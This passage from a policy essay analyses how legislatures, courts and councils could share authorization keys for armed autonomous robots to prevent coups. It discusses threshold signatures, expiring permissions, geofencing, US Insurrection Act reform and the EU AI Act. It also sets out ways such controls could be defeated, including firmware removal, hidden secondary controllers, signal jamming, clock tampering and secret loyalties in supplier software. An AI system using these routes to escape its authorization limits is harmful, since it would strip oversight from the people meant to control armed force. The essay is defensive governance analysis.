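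These precedents suggest that an armed force can accept locks on its most important weapons, and that a lock can be hard to remove even for people who physically hold the weapon. They are less helpful on who should hold the keys, because the launch officers and the people who keep the codes all belong to one chain of command under the president. The officers check whether an order is authentic, not whether it is lawful or sensible, and the US president needs nobody else's consent to give it. In 1975 the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who had asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

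### How many keys should an order need?

Suppose each key-holder approves an unlawful order with probability 0.2, perhaps because of pressure or a misleading description, and approves a lawful order in time with probability 0.9. Nobody has measured these figures for real institutions, so they are only illustrative. If *p* is the probability that one holder approves and the holders decide independently, the probability that an order passes is:

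*P*(*k*, *n*, *p*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. If two of three holders must approve, the formula becomes 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which gives 10.4% for unlawful orders and 97.2% for lawful ones. If all three must approve, it becomes *p*³.

Real holders won't always decide independently. They might belong to the same party, read the same false intelligence report or fear the same general. Suppose they vote as a bloc with probability *b*, so that one decision settles all the votes, and independently the rest of the time. The probability that an order passes is then:

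*bp* + (1 − *b*)*P*(*k*, *n*, *p*)

The last two columns of the table use *b* = 0.5.

| Rule | Unlawful orders that pass | Lawful orders that pass in time | Unlawful, with a bloc half the time | Lawful, with a bloc half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% | 15.2% | 93.6% |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 72.9% | 10.4% | 81.5% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 91.9% | 10.3% | 90.9% |

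If the holders act independently, requiring two of three keys is better than requiring one, because one weak holder can't approve an order alone and one slow holder can't delay it. Requiring all three stops almost every unlawful order but also holds up more than a quarter of lawful ones. Requiring four of five is about as strict and much more reliable, if a country has five suitable institutions.

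Bloc voting weakens the strictest rules the most. When all three keyholders must approve an order, it raises the share of unlawful orders that pass from 0.8% to 10.4%. Adding more keys can't bring that share below 10%, because bloc voting alone lets 10% through. Once a scheme has a few keys, making the holders more independent is therefore likely to help more than adding another holder.

The table also assumes that the president doesn't hold a key. If the president held one of the three keys and always approved their own orders, a two-of-three rule would require approval from only one of the other two holders. Unlawful orders would then pass with probability 1 − 0.8² = 36%, which is worse than giving a single key to one independent institution. It would be safer not to count the approval of whoever gives the order. If parliament and the court both had to approve, and voted independently,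 4% of unlawful orders and 81% of lawful ones would pass.

A president could also keep resubmitting a refused request. If the holders decided afresh each time, at least one of ten unlawful requests would get through a two-of-three rule about 67% of the time. The rules could make a refusal last for a set period, or require an extra key for a repeated request.

The number of approvals required could also rise with the stakes, as in Forethought's design for joint approval of orders. The 2025 report similarly suggests that dangerous AI research projects could require sign-off from more people if they use more computing power.

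### What keys cannot do

A valid signature proves that the key holders approved the text of an order, but the text may be false. The president could ask for 50 robots to "protect ambulances" near parliament and then use them to block parliament's doors. Approving an order also doesn't ensure that a machine follows it. *HDP* (2026), a protocol that records what a human has authorized AI agents to do, leaves other software to check whether the agents' actions match. The chip in a patrol robot could enforce limits on place, time and numbers, but it couldn't verify that the ambulances existed.

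Keys also can't stop an owner who can rebuild the machine. If the signature check were ordinary software, the army might remove it from all 600 robots with one update. If it were in a sealed chip that controlled the power supply, technicians would have to open every robot. At two hours per robot, ten technicians would need five days of work around the clock. Patient plotters could still do it, but more people would know about the plot, and any of them might reveal it.

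If thieves stole the court's share, replacing the public key in every robot would be a nuisance because the hardware is hard to alter. Refreshing the shares instead allows the public key to stay the same.

An outside institution would also need to verify that the chips were in control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that could prove claims about how AI hardware is used. It suggests, "more speculatively", that such a processor in a drone could prove what limits the drone has on its behaviour, but it says that ensuring the processor is properly integrated into the drone is difficult. A robot might contain the approved chip and also a second controller, wired directly to the motors, that accepts commands from someone else. Inspectors would probably have to take some robots apart to find it.

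The last limit is communication, since robots in a mountain valley or under enemy jamming can't receive a newly signed order. They need permissions that the key holders signed beforehand, and someone has to decide how long those permissions stay valid.

### Expiring permissions or an off-switch?

A remote off-switch, which Forethought recommends, stops a robot only if the signal arrives, so someone can keep the robot running by jamming the radio or disconnecting the antenna. With an expiring permission, the chip instead cuts the power at a set time unless it has received a new signed permission. If a plotter cuts the robots off from parliament, they can't receive the next renewal and will shut down.

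| | Expiring permission | Remote off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| What stops the robots | Enough holders decline to renew | Someone sends a stop signal |
| Speed | At the expiry time | Almost at once, if the signal arrives |
| If the link fails | The robots stop at the expiry time | The robots keep going |
| What an enemy could do | Prevent renewal by jamming or attacking the holders | Steal or imitate the stop signal |
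| What a plotter could do | Act before the permission expires, or tamper with the clock | Jam the signal |

If the key holders change their minds, robots can keep operating until their current permission expires. A 12-month permission could leave them running for almost a year. If the abuse starts at a random moment, the average time until expiry is half the length of the permission. Even 24 hours may be too long in a capital, since martial law in South Korea in 2024 lasted about six hours.

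Very short permissions would create more chances for an accidental lapse. With six-hour permissions, the holders would have to renew 120 times in a 30-day month. If each renewal had a 97.2% chance of arriving in time, as in the two-of-three example, the chance of a month without a lapse would be only about 3%. The holders could reduce this risk by issuing overlapping permissions. If they issued a 24-hour permission every six hours, the robots would stop only after four missed renewals in a row. However, the robots could then run for up to 24 hours after the holders stopped signing.

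Permissions should probably last longer at the border than in the capital. A border permission doesn't allow robots to travel to parliament, so letting it run for months is less dangerous. A long permission also prevents an enemy from quickly disarming the border by attacking the key-holders. The robots should also have an off-switch, which is faster than waiting for a permission to expire when the radio works. Each chip needs its own protected clock, or a plotter could extend a permission with a false time signal.

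### Has anyone designed such a system?

There seems to be no published design for military or police AI in which a legislature, court or independent commission holds the authorization keys. Forethought's proposals to require approval from several people don't include a key scheme.

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), an early proposal for a safety switch on autonomous weapons, uses "codified keys" that could control both a drone and its missiles. These keys come from the weapon's sensors rather than from people. If the data trigger conflicting rules, the system waits for another key. This might prevent some mistaken attacks, but it doesn't require any institution's consent.

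The closest design is in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes registering each AI system and attaching digital legal documents to it, such as rules of engagement and a mission plan. Software checks every proposed action against these documents and allows it, refuses it or refers it elsewhere, for example to a responsible person. For chosen types of attack, a "conjunction clause" can require approval from more than one officer, such as a commander and a legal officer. Each officer has a separate copy of the checking software, which releases one share of a credential if it approves the attack. The weapon can fire only when enough shares are combined, so one compromised component can't authorize force.

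In Blycha and colleagues' proposal, a chip inside the weapon would enforce the result, even without a radio link. In a fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where it is likely to lose contact. Its chip checks each manoeuvre against the mission plan and blocks any that the plan doesn't allow. If its commanders withdraw their permission, the drone stops when it receives the message. If no message gets through, the permission expires at the limits set in the plan before take-off.

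Both officers belong to the same defence organisation, so this is internal approval. Software issues the shares by applying rules written in advance, which would matter in a coup because the legal officer's share might go out automatically, without the officer ever seeing the order. The work is at an early stage. Blycha and colleagues leave a formal threat model and empirical tests for later, and plan a separate paper on autonomous weapons. There are also commercial interests behind the design, as LexChip, an Australian company, has applied for a patent on this kind of on-device enforcement.

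The mechanism does not seem to require the approvers to work for the same organisation. Blycha and colleagues also apply their system to allied forces, with each country's software enforcing that country's own limits on joint operations. A parliament and a court could probably replace the two officers. The rules would then have to send every order for the capital to a person in each institution, and someone outside the defence ministry would have to install and inspect the chips.

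## What approval should domestic and police use require?

The simplest rule for domestic use would be a ban. Forethought tentatively suggests that a country should use fully autonomous weapons only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and AI systems. Only human soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, would respond to an armed insurrection by the country's own people.

A ban on domestic use doesn't depend on lawmakers making the right decision during a crisis, but someone still has to decide who counts as an invader. Forethought warns that a "no domestic use" rule could have dangerous edge cases.

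### Who counts as an invader?

In 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia took over Crimea while their government denied sending them. Suppose an enemy sent 20 soldiers in ordinary clothes into a border town of 10,000 people patrolled by robots. If the robots recognized 95% of the soldiers but also mistook 1% of the residents for soldiers, they would pick out 19 soldiers and 100 residents, so about 84% of their targets would be innocent. Even if they mistook only 0.1% of the residents, about a third of their targets would be innocent. Human troops or police should probably do the searching.

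Forethought's rule protects "domestic citizens", but a robot can't see anyone's nationality. A crowd may include foreign students and tourists, and a citizen may be fighting for the enemy. A better rule would protect everyone in the country except members of an attacking force.

The hardest case is a president who claims that a foreign power organized a protest outside parliament and calls the protesters invaders. If the robots were designed to accept his claim, the ban would fail when the country most needed it. Leaders do stretch such labels. In 2025 the Trump administration claimed that protests in the Chicago area were a "rebellion or danger of rebellion", which would have justified calling up the National Guard. Two lower courts rejected the claim, according to GBH (2025). Those judges could hear evidence from both sides, which a robot at a protest can't do.

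An institution outside the executive should decide whether there is an invasion. Germany's constitution offers a model. Only the Bundestag can declare a "state of defence", by a two-thirds majority and with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. If the Bundestag can't meet in time, a standing committee of 48 members from both chambers can decide instead. A similar committee could also approve the use of robots in the capital while most lawmakers were scattered. But if the country is under attack and neither body can act, the constitution treats the declaration as made when the attack began. That provision shouldn't be enough to authorize robots, because the report of an attack would probably come from the executive.

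Forethought's exception for AI systems would let loyal robots fight a plotter's robots. In a coup, though, each side could call the other's machines rogue. The exception would be safer if it applied only to machines that an independent body had identified as rogue, and if it barred attacks that endangered people nearby.

If a country leaves insurrections to human soldiers, it also has to keep enough of them. Forethought doesn't suggest a number. The United States could probably manage with few soldiers, because it has so many police officers. The American Law Institute's *Principles for Insurrection Act Reform* (2024) counts almost 137,000 federal officials who could carry firearms, make arrests or both in 2020, in addition to state and local police. But there would be fewer officers to call on if police forces replaced them with robots too. And if a ban covered the army's robots but not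 the police's, a plotter could use the police robots instead. Forethought would apply similar safeguards to general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into an armed force.

### Geofencing

Geofencing could enforce part of a domestic ban within the robot itself. The robot stores a map of permitted areas and uses satellite signals to check many times a second that it is inside one. If it leaves, a chip cuts power to its weapons and perhaps its motors.

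The map should list only the places where the robot may work. Banning it only from the capital would not protect a television station in the next city or a lawmaker's house in the country. The boundary also has to allow for the weapon's range. A robot that can hit targets two kilometres away could otherwise stop just outside the capital and fire into it.

Satellite signals are weak, so an enemy can jam them or send false ones. If the robots shut down whenever they lost the signal, an enemy could disable the border defences by jamming it. If they kept working, a plotter could keep jamming the signal while moving them to parliament. One compromise is to let them work only until they could have reached a forbidden area. Suppose they lose the signal 200 kilometres from the capital. A truck at 80 kilometres an hour would take two and a half hours to carry them there, so they could safely keep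 working for that long. If a plotter had a transport plane with a speed of 600 kilometres an hour, the safe period would be only 20 minutes.

False signals are harder to deal with because the robot gets no sign that anything is wrong. It can compare the satellite position with data from its wheel sensors and cameras, which makes deception harder but not impossible.

Geofencing uses a digital map to restrict where a machine can operate, and whoever controls the map can lift the restrictions. The Chinese manufacturer DJI long used geofencing to keep its drones away from American airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced many of these blocks with warnings that pilots could dismiss. A defence ministry could lift the restrictions on its robots within hours, unless changes to the map required a signature from parliament or a court.

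### Troops at home under American law

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, the model for O'Keefe's ban on AI, already restricts the use of soldiers to enforce the law in the United States. Anyone who willfully breaks it faces up to two years in prison. The act covers "any part of the Army", which presumably includes an army robot. But it has a gap for the National Guard, the part-time state forces that a president can sometimes take over. According to Lawfare, the act doesn't apply to Guard troops who carry out federal missions while remaining under their governor's command. Republican governors volunteered such troops in 2020, and the first Trump administration used them against Black Lives Matter protesters in Washington.

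The main exception is the Insurrection Act, parts of which date from the 1790s. It lets the president use troops when he considers it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when unrest deprives people of their rights and a state can't or won't protect them. In the second case, the act, as quoted by Good Authority, lets him use the Guard, active-duty forces "or any other means", which seems broad enough to include robots.

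The Insurrection Act sets no time limit on deployments and gives Congress no role. Presidents have invoked it several dozen times, and Eisenhower and Kennedy used it to enforce court orders to desegregate schools. A complete ban on domestic force would therefore have drawbacks, although human troops could enforce such orders without robots.

Courts may not offer much protection either. The Supreme Court held in 1827 that courts could not review the president's decision to call out the militia. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Case Against Deferring to Presidential Invocations of the Insurrection Act* (2026) describes broad deference to the president as the conventional wisdom, which the law professor Joshua Braver disputes.

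Courts blocked Trump's deployment of the National Guard to Chicago in 2025, but he had relied on a statute other than the Insurrection Act. That statute lets a president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute the laws. A district judge blocked the deployment on 9 October, and the Supreme Court left the block in place on 23 December by six votes to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025). The majority thought the statute probably applied only where the regular military could lawfully enforce the law, and the government had identified no authority for that in Illinois, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Trump*. On 31 December Trump gave up his efforts to deploy the Guard over the objections of officials in California, Illinois and Oregon. Just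 Security notes that he could try again by invoking the Insurrection Act or claiming inherent constitutional power, though the ruling's reasoning would make both harder.

A similar case in Washington has gone much more slowly. The city's attorney general sued over a National Guard deployment in September 2025, and a judge found it unlawful that November. In December an appeals court lifted her order to withdraw the troops, and it heard arguments again in October 2026 but had still not ruled in November, according to Glenn, in *Pete Hegseth Expands National Guard’s D.C. Deployment*. About 2,950 troops were still there. A court that takes a year to decide can correct an abuse of power, but its ruling would come too late to stop a coup.

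### Proposals to involve Congress and the courts

Most reform proposals would limit how long a president could use the Insurrection Act without congressional approval. The American Law Institute's principles come from a group of ten lawyers and former officials who served presidents of both parties. Senator Richard Blumenthal's bill, the *Insurrection Act of 2025*, has 19 co-sponsors, none of them Republicans. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, also recommends a time limit but doesn't specify its length.

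| Proposal | When Congress must approve | What courts could do |
|---|---|---|
| American Law Institute principles | After 30 days at most | No new provision for judicial review |
| Insurrection Act of 2025 | After 7 days, then every 14 days | Uphold the president's finding if substantial evidence supports it |
| Brennan Center proposal | After "a short period" | Review the decision, but very deferentially |

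Blumenthal's bill, the most concrete proposal, would allow domestic deployments only as a last resort, for example when an insurrection overwhelmed state authorities. The president would have to state which condition applied and describe the deployment's size, mission and expected duration. Each chamber of Congress would have to vote about 26 times to sustain a deployment for a year. Anyone with a credible fear of injury could sue, and appeals would go straight to the Supreme Court. The bill would also stop Guard troops on federally funded state duty from enforcing the law, which would narrow the gap in the Posse Comitatus Act.

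Two clauses would weaken it during a coup. The first would let the president continue without a vote by issuing a new proclamation that described "a material and significant change" in the facts. Under the second, if the unrest physically prevented Congress from meeting, the seven days would begin only when Congress next met. A president could surround the Capitol, blame rioters for the closure, and keep his authority for as long as lawmakers were kept out. It would be safer to end the authority after a fixed number of days whether or not Congress could meet.

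Some scholars want courts to do more. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, proposes a single modern statute with enforceable limits and judicial review. Braver (2026), in *Eliminating the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Triggers and Deference*, would end judicial deference and remove the power to send troops against obstructions of the law. He would also limit the "protective power", the president's claimed constitutional authority to use troops to protect federal property and functions. Executive Functions' *President Trump Holds the Legal Cards on the Use of the Military* warns that some of the president's other domestic powers have broad triggers and no built-in check by Congress. A president who could no longer use the Insurrection Act might therefore justify deploying robots as protection for federal property such as the Capitol.

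A restriction on the machines themselves would avoid some of this argument, because it would apply whichever power the president cited. O'Keefe's scheme would work this way if Congress made domestic military deployments a Protected Use Case.

Letting a president deploy human troops for seven days without a vote may be reasonable, since the president may have to respond to a riot within hours and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders. The same grace period makes little sense for armed robots. A law could let the president send human soldiers at once in an emergency but require the robots to stay off until Congress approved them. This would combine Forethought's preference for human troops with Blumenthal's time limit.

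### California's approval rule for police equipment

Local police in California already need outside approval for military equipment. A 2021 state law, AB 481, applies to city police, county sheriffs and some other local agencies. It works like this:

1. The department writes a policy that lists each type of equipment, its cost, its purpose and the rules for using it. It publishes the draft at least 30 days before a public hearing.
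2. The city council or county board votes on the policy at an open meeting. It may approve equipment only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and if the policy protects people's rights.
3. The department reports every year on how it used the equipment, what it cost, and any complaints or violations. It must also hold a public meeting about the report.
4. The council or board votes every year on whether to renew its approval.

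Police also need approval to borrow equipment, use equipment for a new purpose, or work with another agency that brings its own. A council therefore still has a say after the purchase, unlike Germany's budget committee.

The state law has no general exception for emergencies, but it has other gaps. It exempts state and federal agencies, as well as standard-issue service weapons. Its equipment list starts with "unmanned, remotely piloted" vehicles, and a department might argue that a self-driving robot is not remotely piloted. A council can close that gap by adding such robots to its own list.

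Councils seem to have approved most of the equipment their departments already owned, and AB 481 provides no statewide count of refusals. The clearest effects have been on proposals that departments dropped or changed after the public read them. In 2022 Oakland's police discussed loading a bomb-disposal robot with live shotgun rounds for emergencies, but abandoned the idea after members of a civilian oversight body objected and the press reported it.

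### San Francisco changes its mind

San Francisco had to adopt a policy under AB 481 the same year. An early draft by Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, would have barred police from using robots as force against any person. The police replaced this ban with permission to use robots as a "deadly force option" when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would work as well.

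The department had about a dozen working robots, all remotely controlled, and said it had no plans to fit them with guns. It wanted to be able to send a robot carrying an explosive charge against an armed attacker. Police in Dallas had killed a gunman this way in 2016, after he shot and killed five officers.

On 29 November 2022 the board approved the policy by eight votes to three. Under an amendment, only a few senior officers could authorize a lethal use, and only after officers had tried other methods or concluded that those wouldn't work. The board would have approved the policy once, and each killing would then have needed only internal approval.

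Local ordinances need two votes, and the second is usually a formality. This time, residents protested at City Hall and the story drew news coverage around the world. On 6 December the board banned robots from using deadly force but sent the question back to a committee, leaving open the possibility of allowing it later.

The San Francisco board's reversal shows that an elected body can withdraw its consent quickly when the public can read a proposal. The reversal depended on a week's delay between the votes. If the first vote had been final, police could have used the new power before enough people noticed. The board was probably also easier to persuade than a national legislature in wartime, since its members were deciding about a rare police tactic and could refuse without giving up much.

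Approval rules can also be weakened later. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy, and keep using it afterwards unless the Board of Supervisors objects. For that technology, the city replaced an approval requirement with something closer to a veto. AB 481 still applies to armed robots because a city can't repeal a state law.

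### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European Union law requires outside approval for a police use of AI that involves no weapons. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned police from identifying people in public places with live facial recognition and similar systems, except for three purposes. Police may use these systems to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must pass its own law to allow any of these uses, and it can set stricter rules.

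Before each use, the police must get permission from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision binds them. The court or authority must be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit the time, the area and the people the police are looking for. For example, a judge might approve a search for one kidnapping suspect at three railway stations for 12 hours. The police could not then use the same cameras to list everyone who went to a demonstration.

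In urgent cases, the police can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. This exception is much narrower than a waiver because a refusal removes most of what the police gained by acting early.

The act does not apply to systems that a country uses only for military, defence or national security purposes. A president could therefore try to avoid the rule by giving the cameras to the army or an intelligence service. This is similar to calling protesters invaders, but he would be reclassifying the system instead of the people.

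National authorities must report each year on the number of requests and their results, so the reports should eventually show how often judges refuse. Compliance is already in dispute in Hungary, which in 2025 banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Civil rights groups argued that this violated Article 5, since attending a banned march is a minor offence and not one of the serious crimes on the act's list. The government could reply that checking recorded images later is not "real-time" identification. If that argument succeeds, police could avoid Article 5's requirement to ask a judge beforehand by waiting a short time after a protest.

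### Are police rules a better model than military ones?

Robots used among a country's own people should generally require approval from more than one institution. Police departments usually buy equipment in peacetime, so a council can take 30 days to read a policy and another week before a final vote. An army facing an invasion may not have that time. The legal standard for police is also clearer. In general, police may use deadly force only against someone who poses a serious and immediate threat, whereas soldiers in a war may attack enemy soldiers just for being enemy soldiers. A president's choice to call a crowd invaders rather than protesters would have less effect on a robot that follows the police standard.

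Local control also divides force among many commanders. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, and a president who wanted control of all their robots would have to win over or override thousands of local officials. This protection would be much weaker in a country with one national force. In South Korea, for example, the police answered to a single chief, and his officers closed off the National Assembly in 2024.

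Many small approvals can still add up to a large danger. If 300 towns each approved five robots from the same manufacturer, there would be 1,500 robots, more than twice as many as in the border fleet. A secret loyalty in the manufacturer's software could affect all of them. Few town councils could test for such a loyalty, so a state or national body should do the technical testing. It should also limit how many robots one supplier may provide.

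The European urgency exception also shouldn't apply to weapons, because police can delete a face match if a judge later refuses permission, but they can't undo a killing. In an emergency, police should send human officers instead of armed robots. A legislature might allow a narrow exception for a case like Dallas, with one remotely controlled robot and a named target, but it should not let a police chief use that exception to deploy a fleet.

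Police rules work best for buying a few robots and using them day to day, with a court authorizing each especially intrusive use. Large deployments also need the national legislature's consent, especially in the capital, where the local government can quickly lose control of the police. Federal law lets the president take over the services of Washington's police for up to 30 days in an emergency without Congress's approval, and Trump did so in August 2025. If those police had armed robots, the city council's limits might not stop a president from sending the robots to the Capitol, unless the robots also needed a key held by Congress.

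## Does shared approval undermine unity of command?

US joint military doctrine defines unity of command as placing all forces under a single commander with the authority to direct them towards a common purpose. Shared approval would badly undermine this if several institutions had to agree on every order during a battle, but it would do much less damage if they agreed on limits beforehand and left one commander free to act within them.

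### What could go wrong with several approvers

Alexander Hamilton made the classic American case for a single commander in *The Federalist*, essays from 1787 and 1788 supporting the new Constitution. In No. 70 he defended having one president instead of an executive council. In No. 74 he added that directing a war calls above all for "the exercise of power by a single hand".

Several approvers can leave a force with orders that don't work together. Suppose enemy troops are approaching a bridge near the border, where the 600 patrol robots are on guard. The president wants the robots to cross and attack. Parliament will agree only to a defence of the near bank, and a court forbids them to fire towards a village on the far side. Each position is reasonable, but together they might leave the robots holding a bank they can't defend. Hamilton pointed to ancient Rome, where quarrels between the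 two consuls repeatedly harmed the republic.

Approval also takes time. Hamilton thought one person would show more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than any group, and faster weapons make delay more dangerous. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who was responsible for defending North American airspace, told senators that people should supervise some systems instead of making every decision, so that the military could act at "the speed of relevance" (DiNapoli quotes the testimony). Defense Secretary Hegseth complained in September 2026 that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

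Hegseth already finds the Pentagon's own reviewers too slow. His counter-drone memo requires anyone who has waited 30 days for an approval to notify his office, and officials who refuse a request to explain why in writing, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A legislature would probably take even longer to approve a request and be more likely to leak the plan.

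If an operation fails, the institutions that approved it can blame one another. Suppose the robots abandon the bridge and 200 villagers die. The president blames parliament's conditions, parliament blames the president's intelligence, and the court says nobody told it about the enemy's artillery. Hamilton thought that sharing executive power tended "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

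An enemy can exploit all of this by choosing when to attack. Suppose the approvers need 20 minutes on 95% of days but eight hours on the other 5%, such as public holidays. The average delay is 43 minutes, but an enemy that knows which days are slow can count on eight hours. It could also cut the approvers' communications, or stage an attack so ambiguous that they argue about whether it is one. If it expected a slow response, it might launch an attack it otherwise wouldn't risk.

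In the United States, the argument is also constitutional. The president is commander in chief, and in 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in a separate opinion that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". A president could argue that requiring a legislator's consent to move a robot unit is such interference. But the Constitution also lets Congress raise armies, fund them for up to two years at a time, and "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Hamilton accepted this division, and in Federalist No. 69 he described the commander in chief as the "first General and admiral" of forces that the legislature raises and regulates. Courts have seldom had to decide where regulation ends and command begins. A vote on each advance in a foreign war looks like command, but a law that bans army robots from American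 cities unless Congress approves them looks like regulation, much as the Posse Comitatus Act does.

### The June 2026 memorandum on military AI

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09 and told the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also requires military AI to operate lawfully, and it defines the chain of command as the people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". As written, it therefore places a criminal order outside the chain of command, and an AI system that refused such an order would comply with the memorandum.

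In practice the two duties can diverge because someone has to decide whether an objective is lawful. The table compares a robot that follows its superiors' view of the law with one that follows the law itself.

| Situation | Obeys the chain of command | Obeys the law |
|---|---|---|
| A colonel with no authority to do so orders robots to seize a television station | Refuses | Refuses |
| The president orders robots to keep lawmakers out of parliament, and his lawyers call this lawful | Obeys | Refuses, if it judges that the lawyers are wrong |
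| A court orders the robots to leave parliament, but the president tells them to stay | Stays | Leaves, if the court has the power to give that order |
| Two people claim to be president, and both give orders | Can't tell whom to obey | Obeys the lawful president, if the law is clear |

A chain of command already depends on law, since only the law can determine who is at the top when an election is disputed. But a robot that obeys the law could misread a treaty and stop fighting in a lawful war. Commanders have good reason to fear this, so tests of whether robots refuse unlawful orders should also include many lawful orders that look suspicious.

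*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the policy by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, asks whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress gets to decide what is lawful. He finds no answer in the memorandum and thinks Congress should set the limits. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than change. He supports making commanders accountable for how they use AI, but argues that this works only if the people enforcing the rules respect institutional checks. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service"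 to constitutional rights.

Trump made commanders and agency heads responsible for following the rules, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

Another clause requires the government to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block or disable AI that troops depend on. This would probably rule out giving an authorization key to the supplier, but it doesn't obviously exclude Congress or the courts, since they are neither companies nor adversaries.

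### Approving limits in advance

The objection mostly applies when institutions approve orders one at a time. They could instead approve limits before the fighting starts. For the bridge, parliament might let the robots defend a 20-kilometre strip, pursue attackers up to five kilometres across the border, and fire near the village only at units shooting from it. One commander would then direct the whole battle without asking for further approval.

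*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes setting such limits in an "advance control directive", which would record what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for people, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. The idea is borrowed from the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide.

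Before signing, the people responsible would work with the system in exercises and simulations. Engineers would slow down a fast system, such as one that fires at incoming missiles, so that people could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a months-long patrol. After an accident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

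Devitt offers a method but leaves the legal requirements for later. Her directive is also meant to preserve military command, so approval would be internal to the military unless a legislature or court also had to sign the directive.

The Pentagon already uses advance approval to save time. Under the counter-drone memo, reviewers should rely on relevant earlier approvals and test data, and they may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. A legislature could similarly approve limits in advance and vote again only when a commander wanted to exceed them.

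This also takes away much of the enemy's advantage, since attacking on a public holiday gains nothing if permission to defend the border is already in force. An enemy could still look for an attack that the permission doesn't cover, so its limits should be broad for defence against foreign forces. It could include a reserve power, such as 24 extra hours outside the approved strip to rescue troops under fire, as long as that power never applied in the capital.

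Responsibility can also become clearer. Under Devitt's conditions, people can be blamed only if they were free to decide, knew enough and could reasonably foresee the result. Lawmakers who had studied the simulations could meet those conditions for the limits, though not for a particular strike. Parliament would answer for forbidding fire near the village, and the commander for abandoning the bridge when the limits allowed him to hold it. Hamilton's warning about hidden faults applies better to a private council than to a recorded vote and a signed order. Still, if the limits were vague, Parliament and the commander could both blame the wording.

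### Dividing control within the hierarchy

Forethought's first design, in which each junior officer controls a small group of weapons, needs no outside approval during a battle. Each officer still has one superior, so the weapons don't receive conflicting orders. Passing orders down through these officers takes the commander a little time, as it does with human soldiers.

American military doctrine already allows considerable division of control. Marine commanders keep control of their own aircraft, which mainly support Marines on the ground, but make flights available to the joint commander for air defence, long-range attacks and reconnaissance. The joint commander can still redirect the aircraft. Unity of command therefore doesn't require one person to control every machine directly.

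If a joint commander can reassign robots, a plotter could use that power to take them from an officer who refused an order and give them to a more willing one. A law could let the commander reassign robots freely abroad but require outside consent to do so at home.

US joint doctrine from the 2010s made a similar distinction, though the approval it required came from within the chain of command. In a major emergency, a regional commander could temporarily take control of nearly all American forces in the region. But the head of Northern Command, whose region includes the United States, needed the defence secretary's approval to take over other commands' forces at home.

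### Sharing approval only for the biggest decisions

Institutions could also limit shared approval to domestic use and major changes of objective. A general fighting abroad might then give thousands of orders in a month, perhaps without needing outside consent for any of them.

Major changes of objective often leave time to deliberate. In autumn 1950, United Nations forces had driven North Korea's army out of the South and had to decide whether to invade the North. The UN General Assembly endorsed the aim of a unified Korea on 7 October, 22 days after the landing at Inchon reversed the course of the war. American troops crossed the border in force within days, and General Douglas MacArthur commanded the UN forces throughout. The vote shows that a large body can consider a new objective without trying to run the campaign. It didn't make the decision wise, because China soon intervened and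 drove the UN forces back.

"Major" is hard to define. Moving from defending a border to occupying the neighbouring country clearly qualifies. Pursuing a retreating enemy for five kilometres might not, but repeating the pursuit every day for a month would amount to an invasion. A limit on total distance from the border would be easier to enforce than a ban on "changing the objective".

### Stopping a missile

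The objection succeeds completely against shared approval of individual missile interceptions. Suppose a missile will hit a city five minutes after launch. Radar needs one minute to confirm its path, and the interceptor must leave at least 90 seconds before impact. That leaves 150 seconds for a decision. If a parliamentary officer and a judge each took two minutes, one after the other, approval would come 90 seconds too late. If they decided at the same time, 30 seconds would remain, but they would have the same radar data as the crew and would probably understand it less well.

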